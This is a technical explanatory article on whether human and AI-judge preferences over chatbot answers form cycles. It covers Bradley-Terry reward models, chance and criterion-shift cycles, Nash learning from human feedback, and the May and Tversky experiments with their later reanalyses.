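# Cyclic preferences in chatbot comparisons: whether they occur, and how a change of criterion or user requirement can imitate them

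## Preference cycles and what must be held fixed to find one

A preference is cyclic when a judge prefers option A to option B, B to C, and C to A. Economists, psychologists and voting theorists have long studied such cycles. They now matter to people who train chatbots, because the standard training method gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Several research groups have proposed replacements for that method, partly because they hold that human preferences over chatbot answers do contain cycles. Whether they do depends on what counts as the same preference across the three comparisons.

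A judge compares three answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two at a time. Answer A is a page long and covers how air scatters light, why sunsets are red and why the sky is not violet. Answer B is a paragraph on scattering alone. Answer C is one sentence: air scatters blue light more than red, so blue light reaches the eye from every direction. The judge picks A over B and B over C, each time because the chosen answer explains more. Then the judge compares C with A, finds a page too much for such a small question, and picks C. Each choice is sensible, but the judge has no favourite because every answer lost to one of the others.

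A preference cycle takes at least three comparisons, each of a different pair. A judge who picks A over B in the morning and B over A in the afternoon has changed an answer about one pair, which is a simpler kind of inconsistency. Because a cycle takes several comparisons, something else may change between them. In the example, a wish for a full explanation decided two of the comparisons, and a wish for a short one decided the other.

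A *response* is a chatbot's answer to a question. A *triad* is a set of three responses to the same question, with every pair compared. Preferences are *transitive* if, whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, A is also preferred to C. If C is preferred to A instead, the triad is a *cycle*, known in older statistical writing as a circular triad.

If the judge always picks a winner, checking responses three at a time is enough to detect whether its preferences are cyclic. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, equate transitivity with the existence of one ranking that agrees with every pairwise outcome. When no such ranking exists, some three responses form a cycle. For example, suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If it also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers A to C, then A, C and D do.

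### Why no scores can fit a cycle

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, write it in this form:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. The proof that no scores fit a cycle takes two lines:

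- If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), so r(A) > r(C).
- If C usually beats A, then r(C) > r(A), which contradicts the line above.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives the same argument, which does not depend on the particular curve. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a wider family of models in which another rising curve replaces σ, and the two lines hold for all of them. However, the two lines describe only what *usually* happens. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will still occasionally produce a cycle, much as the better chess player sometimes loses.

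The Bradley-Terry model also rules out many preferences that contain no cycle. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88 percent of the time. If A beats C only 60 percent of the time, the order A, B, C is intact, but no set of scores reproduces all three win rates. The part of the win rates that scores cannot reproduce is the *cyclic component*, and *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes clear that preferences can have one and still be transitive. The win rates in this example violate strong stochastic transitivity, which *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines as the requirement that A beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A poor Bradley-Terry fit therefore does not establish that a dataset contains cycles.

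This matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they learn a *reward model* from people's judgements and then use it to train the system (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For chatbots, people typically pick the better of two responses, the developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to the picks, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. Every response then wins half of its comparisons overall. Halpern and colleagues prove that with complete data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted scores rank responses by their overall win rate. All three responses therefore get the same score, and the model predicts an even split for pairs on which people divide 70 to 30.

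*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the existence of such cycles as settled. It states that "Human preferences exhibit cycles" and that this happens "when different attributes dominate different comparisons". The paper points to Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a game between two players. Zhang and colleagues also cite intransitive human preferences as a reason for their alternative to Bradley-Terry, and illustrate them with someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. Different attributes could dominate different comparisons in two situations. Someone may have asked the judge for different things in different comparisons, or the judge may have heard the same request three times and weighed the attributes differently each time.

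### What can differ between the three comparisons

Six things can change while a judge works through a triad. The middle column of the table below shows how each change could produce the cycle about the blue sky.

| What can differ | How it could produce the cycle | What an experimenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A patient reader makes two of the choices and a hurried reader makes the last | Analyse each judge's triads separately |
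| Question | The last comparison comes from a user who asked for one line | Repeat the question word for word |
| Criterion, the standard the judge has to apply | The instructions call for completeness twice and readability once | Print the same standard with every pair |
| Requirement, what the user needs, stated or not | The judge pictures an adult reader twice and a small child once | Describe the user in the instructions |
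| Order of presentation | The judge favours whichever response comes first, and A, B and C take turns there | Randomise the order, or show both orders |
| Attention | The judge skims A the last time | Repeat each pair and see how often the choice changes |

Changes in the first four rows produce an *apparent cycle*, one that disappears once somebody records the judge, question, criterion or requirement behind each comparison. *Pooled judgements*, which combine comparisons by several people or on several questions into one set of win rates, are especially prone to apparent cycles. Researchers usually treat cycles in language models' own preferences as noise around one ordering, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that combining choices from several coherent orderings also produces cycles.

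A *chance cycle* comes from random error by a judge whose underlying preferences are transitive. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat most cycles from an *AI judge* (a language model asked which of two responses is better) as chance cycles. They write that cycles on a single dimension typically indicate random error, but concede that responses with different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity, could produce genuine cycles. Their noise model assumes that error dominates, and counting cycles cannot test that assumption.

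The remaining case is the *fixed-criterion cycle*, in which the judge, question, responses, criterion and requirement all stay the same and there is still more cycling than error explains. A reward model that takes the requirement as an input can remove an apparent cycle caused by a change of requirement, because it can give response C a high score for the hurried reader and a low one for the curious reader. This kind of repair doesn't work for a fixed-criterion cycle, because the requirement and criterion are already constant.

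A criterion is easiest to hold fixed when it is narrow. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had language models decide which of two households was more vulnerable, which the prompt defined as more likely to need homeless services again within two years. An instruction to pick the better response overall can be worded identically in every comparison, but it still lets the judge prioritize completeness in one and brevity in the next. If the judge of the blue-sky answers worked under that instruction throughout and kept making the same three choices, the result would count as a fixed-criterion cycle even though the judge's reasons shifted.

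Order of presentation needs its own precaution because a bias towards the first response is systematic. Randomising the order makes that bias behave like random error. Pokharel and colleagues randomised the order because language models are known to be sensitive to it. According to Zhang and colleagues, models trained to compare pairs remain sensitive to order even when their developers shuffle the two responses in the training data.

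### How often error alone produces a cycle

Suppose a judge's true order is A, B, C, and on each pair the judge picks the wrong response with probability e, independently of the other pairs. Two combinations of slips lead to a cycle. The judge can get A against B and B against C right but A against C wrong, with probability (1 − e)²e. Or the judge can get the two neighbouring pairs wrong and A against C right, with probability e²(1 − e). Every other combination yields a ranking, even if it is the wrong one. Adding the two gives

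P(cycle) = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

At an error rate of 5 percent, just under 5 percent of triads are cyclic. The share rises to 9 percent at an error rate of 10 percent and to 16 percent at an error rate of 20 percent. A judge who flips a coin has an error rate of 50 percent and produces cycles in a quarter of triads, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

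The error rate e is hard to observe, but repeated comparisons let us estimate the rate of chance cycles without it. When the same judge compares the same pair twice, the two choices disagree if exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). The expected rate of chance cycles is half of that, so a judge who changes 18 percent of choices on a second showing should produce cycles in about 9 percent of triads. Any measurement of annotators' consistency therefore gives a baseline, though a rough one, because the calculation assumes that slips are independent across comparisons. A judge who misreads response A once and keeps the mistaken impression will misplace A in every comparison and produce no cycle.

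A single choice can account for most of the cycles in a small dataset. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces data from Kendall and Babington Smith, who wrote about counting cycles in 1940. A dog chose between six foods, two at a time. Of the 20 possible sets of three foods, five form cycles, exactly the average for random choices. Four of the five include one odd choice, apple over meat, and reversing it would leave a single cycle. The standard test on that page compares a judge's count with random choosing, which is the wrong comparison for finding fixed-criterion cycles. To indicate those, the count has to exceed what a transitive judge with a realistic error rate would produce.

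Real judges also don't err equally often on every pair, because close responses are harder to tell apart. Pokharel and colleagues derive the cycle probability with a separate error rate for each pair. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the scores of A, B and C are spaced one point apart. This judge errs 27 percent of the time on neighbouring responses and 12 percent on A against C, and produces a cycle about 13 percent of the time. An investigator who instead put the average error rate into e(1 − e) would get 17 percent. That overestimates the cycles expected from error alone, so the investigator could miss a real excess.

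How common cycles appear to be also depends on whether one counts whole sets of responses or triads. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a judge who was right 90 percent of the time compared sets of eight to twelve responses, and nearly 95 percent of the sets contained at least one cycle. By the formula, only 9 percent of the same judge's triads are cyclic.

A cycle rate above one quarter, the maximum of e(1 − e), can arise without a fixed-criterion cycle. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) considers a judge who has several transitive orderings in mind and draws one at random for each pair. Suppose the orderings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, all equally likely. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The chance of a cycle is then (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, the most this procedure can give.

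Suppose a judge switches equally often among three orderings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Over many rounds, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, even though every choice follows a transitive ordering. Repeating the comparisons would therefore not reveal the switching. If each ordering belongs to a criterion that someone could have recorded, the cycle is only apparent. If the instructions never changed and the switching happened only in the judge's head, we cannot tell from the choices alone how to classify the cycle.

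### Ties

So far the judge has always picked a winner. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) also covers ties. Without ties, a triad is either a ranking or a cycle. With ties, there are seven types of triad. Three are inconsistent, and only one of those is a cycle. In the second, the judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. This need not be a mistake, since a reader may overlook ten extra words but notice twenty. In the third, the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but calls A and C equal. Counting inconsistent triads can therefore give a much larger number than counting cycles in the same data.

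Researchers also disagree about what to do with a tie. Liu and colleagues record no preference for a tied pair, so a triad with a tie in it cannot be a cycle. Four responses can still form a loop, however, even if no three of them do. Halpern and colleagues mention the convention of counting a tie as half a win for each side. Other studies force a choice, and Kułakowski quotes the old advice that an undecided judge should "toss a mental coin". A judge who finds all three responses in a triad equally good will produce a cycle a quarter of the time by tossing a coin for each pair, but will never produce one if the experimenter lets them record ties.

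## Mathematical arguments that cycles can arise

Cycles can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. In the best-known proof, several people each have a consistent ranking, but their combined choices form a cycle. A single judge who follows one instruction throughout can also produce cycles, and those cases are more relevant to cycles under a fixed criterion.

### Pooling people who disagree

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people each score the same three responses to a question and prefer the higher-scoring of any two.

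| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |

Each person's preferences are transitive because they come from putting three numbers in order. But persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. If a developer picks one of the three people at random for each comparison, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. This is a *majority cycle*, also called a Condorcet cycle.

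The judge in the previous section switched between these same three rankings. Here each ranking belongs to a different person, so the cycle is only apparent.

The cycle also depends on counting choices instead of adding scores. Each response has a total score of 15, so adding the scores would give a three-way tie. If person 3 raised A's score from 9 to 20, A would have the highest total, but no choice would change, so the cycle would remain.

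Munos and colleagues show that preferences between chatbots can form a cycle even when responses are judged on a single scale of quality. Suppose one chatbot produces responses worth 2, 4 or 9 points, each equally often, a second produces responses worth 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces responses worth 3, 5 or 7. A judge who always picks the response with more points will prefer the first chatbot's response to the second's, the second's to the third's, and the third's to the first's, each with probability 5/9. This judge's preferences between individual responses never form a cycle. A cycle in chatbots' win rates is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences over responses.

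None of this requires individuals to have cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues leave open whether they do, citing Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments as part of a long-running debate. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, allow that an individual's preferences may be transitive and base their argument on the preferences of populations.

### What Nash learning does with a cycle

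Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then looks for the policy (the chatbot's probabilities of giving each response) that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′)

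In the example with three people, a chatbot that always gives A loses two times in three to one that always gives C. Always giving B or always giving C likewise loses two times in three to one of the other responses. A chatbot that gives each response a third of the time does better. Against an opponent that always gives A, it ties when it gives A (counted as half a win), wins a third of the time when it gives B, and wins two thirds of the time when it gives C. That averages to one half, and the same holds against opponents that always give B or always give C. This even mix is the Nash equilibrium, and as Zhou and colleagues note, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

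Another example from Munos and colleagues compares the Nash solution with reward-based training. The first type of person always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each type splits evenly on the other two pairs. Suppose the first type makes up 30 percent of the population and the other two 35 percent each. The Nash solution gives A and B 35 percent of the time each and C 30 percent. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores A slightly above the others, so a chatbot trained only to maximise that score gives A every time. If the first type grows to slightly more than a third, the reward-trained chatbot switches to giving B every time, while the Nash mix hardly changes.

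Munos and colleagues regard the mix as better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. That is reasonable if the chatbot cannot tell users apart. If it can, a separate reward model for each person is a better option. Each person in the table above has a different favourite, so the even mix gives them their favourite only a third of the time, whereas separate reward models could provide it every time.

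Nash learning can choose a single response even when there is a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but a fourth response beats all three with 51 to 53 percent of the vote. The Nash solution always gives the fourth response. They prove that, without ties, the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats every other, whether or not the others form a cycle.

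### Why cycles become likely as responses multiply

The same paper contains the strongest theoretical claim that reward models cannot represent human preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues assume that every person has a strict ranking of the responses, which rules out individual cycles. They count a reward model as capturing the group's preferences if, in each pair, it gives the higher score to the response the majority prefers. They prove that, without ties, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

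The two-line proof in the previous section covers one direction. For the other, suppose there is no cycle. Then some response beats all the rest, and we can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the remaining responses. These scores only have to reproduce which response wins, not by how much, so this is a weaker requirement than fitting the Bradley-Terry model.

Standard training can still miss a ranking that exists. In another of the paper's examples, two people rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats A and B by three votes to two each, so there is no cycle. But A wins 70 percent of its comparisons and C only 60 percent, because everyone prefers A to B. Bradley-Terry scores follow the overall win rate, so they put A first.

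The second part of the argument concerns how often cycles occur. Suppose each person's ranking is drawn at random, with every possible ranking equally likely. Voting theorists call this assumption the *impartial culture*. For at least three people and n responses, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding cycles therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

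Three people can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle. Under random rankings, any particular triad therefore has a one in 18 chance of being cyclic, however many responses are compared. But the chance that at least one triad is cyclic grows with the number of responses. Thirty responses can be divided into ten triads that share no responses and so behave independently. The chance that at least one of these is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44 percent. With 300 responses, it is 99.7 percent. The chance of a cycle among all the responses is higher still, because this calculation ignores overlapping triads.

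The probability of a majority cycle among three responses depends on the number of people and on how their rankings are randomly drawn. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) collects several of the standard figures for large groups.

| Assumption | Number of people | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| All six strict rankings equally likely | 3 | 5.6% |
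| All six strict rankings equally likely | Very large | 8.8% |
| All 13 rankings equally likely, with ties allowed | 1,000,001 | 5.6% |
| Every division of the group among the six strict rankings equally likely | Very large | 6.25% |

The 8.8 percent figure comes from the formula 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3). The first term is the rate of cycles for a judge who flips a coin for each pair. The second term lowers that rate because each person has a ranking, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C cannot also vote for C over A. The last row matches a simulation by Liu, Long and colleagues, who found cycles in about 6 percent of cases and concluded that the probability is "not small" even for three responses.

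### How realistic the random rankings are

Under the impartial culture, no response is better than any other on average, so a correct answer and a string of gibberish are equally likely to come first. Liu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and extend their theorem to the *Luce model*, in which each response has a positive weight. A person fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The theorem still holds if the weights stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows.

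Under this extension, a reward model can still reproduce all the win rates in the whole population. The Luce model gives the probability that a person ranks response i above response j as wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log w as the score, so the population's win rates contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem are the group equivalent of chance cycles. They arise because a fixed number of people are asked about an ever-growing number of responses, so that somewhere the majority in the panel differs from the majority in the population.

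For example, if three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three people produces a majority cycle 2.5 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than one time in a thousand. Liu, Long and colleagues keep the panel size fixed and leave open what happens when the panel and the number of responses both grow. They also point out that in practice annotators usually rank only a few responses.

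Tsetlin and colleagues show more generally that, for three options and a very large sample, the impartial culture gives the highest probability of a cycle of any distribution of rankings, except those whose majority preferences are already intransitive. In such a sample, the probability is zero unless all three pairs are tied in the population or the population's majority preferences are intransitive. They conjecture that the impartial culture is also the worst case for more than three options.

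A small sample can show a cycle that is absent from the population, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose 52 percent of people rank the responses A, B, C, while 24 percent rank them B, C, A and 24 percent rank them C, A, B. The population prefers A to B and B to C by 76 to 24, and A to C by 52 to 48, so there is no cycle. But in a random panel of 101 people, C beats A about a third of the time, and the result is then nearly always a cycle. With 10,001 people, C beats A only about three times in 100,000. A dataset with only a few votes per pair could easily contain many cycles of this kind.

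Whether a population has a majority cycle of its own depends on how people disagree. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List, 2001) gives an exact test devised by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. The six rankings of three responses form three opposite pairs: A-B-C and C-B-A, B-C-A and A-C-B, and C-A-B and B-A-C. For each pair, subtract the number of people with the second ranking from the number with the first. The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A exactly when all three differences are positive and none is as large as the other two combined. If all three are negative and the same limit on size holds, the cycle runs the other way.

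This test rules out cycles in some familiar situations. Suppose A, B and C are the page, the paragraph and the sentence about why the sky is blue, and people disagree only about the ideal length. Nobody ranks the paragraph last, because it is always closer to their ideal than at least one of the other two, so nobody has the ranking A-C-B or C-A-B. The second difference therefore cannot be negative and the third cannot be positive, so a cycle in either direction would require people to disagree about something besides length.

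List also shows that the impartial culture is unstable. If the probabilities of the six rankings differ even slightly but systematically, the chance of a cycle usually goes to zero as more people vote. If the differences follow the pattern of the three-person example, the chance goes to one instead. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and List considers a chance near zero more plausible because observed cycles are rare.

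### One judge who counts criteria

The table of three people also works for a single judge if accuracy, completeness and clarity replace the people and the judge picks whichever response is better on more of these criteria. A beats B on accuracy (2 against 1) and clarity (9 against 8). B beats C on completeness (6 against 5) and clarity (8 against 7). C beats A on accuracy (3 against 2) and completeness (5 against 4).

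Nothing changes between the comparisons, so this is a fixed-criterion cycle, and repeating the comparisons gives the same result every time. If the judge ranked the responses on each criterion separately, all three rankings would be transitive, just as each person's ranking was. But each person could receive the response they liked best, while this judge still has to weigh all three criteria to choose one response for one user.

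The cycle arises because the judge counts wins and ignores their size, so a one-point lead on accuracy counts as much as a fifty-point lead. If the judge added the scores instead, all three responses would tie at 15. If the judge weighted the criteria differently before adding, the result might be a ranking or another tie, but it could not be a cycle.

With three criteria and no ties, a cycle requires the three rankings to be rotations of one another, as they are in the table. If the criteria ranked the responses independently and at random, this would happen in one triad in 18. In practice, accuracy and completeness probably tend to agree, and if any two criteria produce the same ranking, that ranking decides every comparison, so there is no cycle. However, the reassuring results for large populations do not apply here, because a judge has only a few criteria. Kenneth May's 1954 experiment,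 covered in the next section, tested whether people choose in this way.

### One judge with one rule

Even a simple rule about two attributes can produce a cycle. Suppose a judge has the instruction "Prefer the more accurate answer, unless the gap is under 10 points; then prefer the shorter one." The responses are as follows:

| Response | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 300 words |
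| B | 84% | 200 words |
| C | 78% | 100 words |

A and B differ by 6 points in accuracy, so B wins because it is shorter. B and C also differ by 6 points, so C wins for the same reason. But A and C differ by 12 points, so A wins on accuracy. The preferences form a cycle because B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

Ignoring small differences in accuracy, as the rule does, is reasonable if accuracy is hard to measure. However, "about equally accurate" is not transitive. A is about as accurate as B, and B as C, but A is clearly more accurate than C. A judge who could call the first two pairs equal would produce no cycle, but this rule produces one because it breaks those ties by length.

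The cycle depends on how the responses are spaced in accuracy. If C's accuracy were 82 percent, every gap would be under 10 points, and C would win both its comparisons on length. If B's accuracy were 79 percent instead, A would beat both of the others on accuracy. In general, this rule produces a cycle only if the middle response is within 10 points of each of the others in accuracy, the most and least accurate are at least 10 points apart, and the more accurate responses are longer.

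How often that happens depends on the chatbot's responses as much as on the judge. Suppose the accuracy of each response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 100 percent. If length is unrelated to accuracy, about 3 percent of triads are cyclic. If the more accurate response is always longer, almost 19 percent are. A researcher who chose responses with the right spacing could produce a cycle every time, so a high rate of cycles in a purpose-built set is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

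Tversky designed his 1969 experiment to test whether people follow rules like this without being told to. Uneven attention to different attributes can also make win rates cyclic, and a later section discusses this in connection with votes on deployed chatbots.

A small change to the instruction removes the cycle. Suppose the judge sorts responses into bands of accuracy (70 to 79, 80 to 89, and 90 or above), prefers the response in the higher band, and prefers the shorter one only if both are in the same band. A now beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. This rule also ignores some small differences in accuracy, but a response's band and length don't depend on which response it is compared with. The judge could combine them into a single score, such as 1,000 points per band minus the number of words, as long as no response reaches 1,000 words. Under the original rule, whether accuracy or length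 matters depends on the other response in the pair, so no such score exists. Giving each response a single fixed score therefore guarantees transitive preferences, but keeping the wording of the criterion the same does not.

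## Laboratory tests of cyclic choice in individual people

Alignment papers often cite two experiments, by Kenneth May in 1954 and Amos Tversky in 1969, as evidence of cycles in individual people. In both, some people made cyclic choices. Psychologists still disagree about whether those people had cyclic preferences or had transitive preferences but changed them or made mistakes when choosing.

### May's marriage partners

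May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth. A student who chose whichever option was better on more attributes, like the judge who counted criteria in the previous section, would therefore choose in a cycle. Seventeen students chose in this cycle. The opposite cycle requires choosing C over B, which only five students did. May argued that utility theory, which gives every option a score, cannot describe many people's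 preferences even approximately.

The experiment's weakness is that each student made each choice only once. 39 students chose A over B, 57 chose B over C and 33 chose C over A. If each student's three choices had been unrelated to one another, those totals would have produced about 19 cycles, slightly more than the 17 May found. A student who might have picked either A or C on a given day could easily have been one of the 17.

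### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted May's experiment among those that had failed to detect a significant violation of transitivity. Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could reliably produce cycles, and stated that the work did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. The main experiment used five gambles:

| | Gamble a | Gamble b | Gamble c | Gamble d | Gamble e |
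|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Average payout | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook small differences in chance and choose the bigger prize, but to notice large differences and choose the better chance. This is the threshold rule from the previous section, with chance in place of accuracy and prize in place of length.

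Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who chose the gamble with the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but chose e over a. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make them less likely to remember earlier choices.

For six of the eight participants, the majority choices formed cycles. Participant 1, for instance, chose a over c 70 percent of the time and c over e 60 percent of the time, but e over a 85 percent of the time. The violation was significant in five people by Tversky's statistical test. One participant described using almost exactly the threshold rule. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

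The spacing of the gambles mattered, as it should under the threshold rule. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles in a single session. Thirteen met the screening criterion with the original set, six with a set in which the chances were further apart, and eight with a set in which the prizes were closer together.

A second experiment was closer to judging chatbot answers. Thirty-six students chose between college applicants who had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions said that intellectual ability mattered most, that the other factors had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Tversky kept the 15 students who tended to ignore small differences in intellectual ability, estimated how large a gap each one ignored, and used that gap to construct new applicant profiles. About 31 percent of these students'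 triads were cyclic, compared with the 20 percent Tversky expected if preferences were transitive but choices included some error. When shown the cycles, one student suspected a mistake, but after hearing the threshold rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

### Two tests for a cycle in repeated choices

Tversky called a person's preferences transitive if they satisfied *weak stochastic transitivity*: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that somebody who switches between rankings, like the judge in the first section, can fail this test while holding a transitive order at every moment. Their example is an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest meeting place.

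Suppose the judge of the three answers about the blue sky has four moods, and each mood comes with a ranking:

| Ranking | Share of the time | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35% | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 30% | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 25% | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Win rate | | 60% | 65% | 65% |

Every row is a ranking of A, B and C, but A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, so the judge fails weak stochastic transitivity.

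Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test that such a judge would pass. No ranking can have "yes" in all three columns, because that would be a cycle. Each ranking therefore contributes at most two, and so does any average of rankings:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the *triangle condition*. The judge's win rates sum to 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.90, so the judge meets it. The same limit applies to the cycle in the other direction. Five options form ten triads, which gives 20 conditions. Regenwetter and colleagues note that a person who meets all 20 could have drawn every choice from some mixture of rankings.

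Some choice patterns satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle condition, so the triangle condition is not simply a more lenient test. Suppose somebody chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent. The majority choices form the ranking A, B, C, so they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But this person chooses C over A 30 percent of the time, so the sum is 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 2.10, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

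Win rates are estimated from a limited number of choices, so a sum slightly above 2 may be due to chance. Participant 1 in Tversky's experiment reached 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15 on gambles a, c and e, with 20 choices per pair. A significance test is needed to tell whether this is more than chance, but the usual one is not valid here. When someone's choices violate one of these conditions, the closest probabilities that satisfy it lie on its boundary, where the standard chi-square distribution does not apply. Iverson and Falmagne pointed this out in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's eight participants had significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

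### The case for shifting but transitive preferences

Using a corrected test, Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one triangle condition, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01). Participant 1 broke six of the 20 conditions, but not significantly (p = 0.34). They add that Tversky had picked these eight out of 18 because they were prone to cycles, so the single significant result might be a false positive. If all 18 had held transitive orders, the chance of at least one result that extreme would have been about one in six.

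Tversky had already argued that screening doesn't affect whether a particular person violates transitivity. He was right, because the main data came from new choices made after the screening. But screening greatly affects how common cycles appear, so any estimate of how many people show them should be based on all 18 people screened.

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Of 107 data sets that combined many people's choices, 12 exceeded the triangle limits and four did so significantly, about as many as a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce. However, combining people's choices weakens this evidence because it can hide cycles. If half of the people had one cycle and half had the opposite one, every pair would split evenly and the combined data would stay within the limits. In the few studies with many choices from each individual,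 none of five people exceeded the limits significantly, but four of 12 gray jays did.

Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening for their own experiment. Each student chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair from three sets: Tversky's gambles adjusted for inflation, gambles with equal average payouts, and gambles for prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student significantly violated the triangle condition in both cash sets, and nobody did in the set with other prizes. To check that the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce, and the test rejected 77 percent of them.

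Their results also show that the number of cycles is a poor guide to whether a student's choices violate the triangle condition. Each student judged 200 triads per set, ten in each of twenty rounds. One student's choices contained 49 cycles, about as many as coin flips would produce, but satisfied every triangle condition. The student who violated the condition had only 29 cycles in one of the two sets.

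Someone who chooses by flipping a coin also passes the triangle test, with a sum of 1.5. Passing means only that some mixture of rankings could have produced the choices, even if the person never had those rankings in mind.

### Birnbaum's reply

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum rejects both tests. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person whose true ranking is A, then B, then C, but who mistakenly chooses the lower-ranked option 10 percent of the time for A against B and B against C, and 30 percent of the time for A against C. This person chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time, the same figures that Regenwetter and colleagues presented as impossible for a mixture of rankings. A person with one fixed ranking can therefore fail the triangle test because of ordinary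 error.

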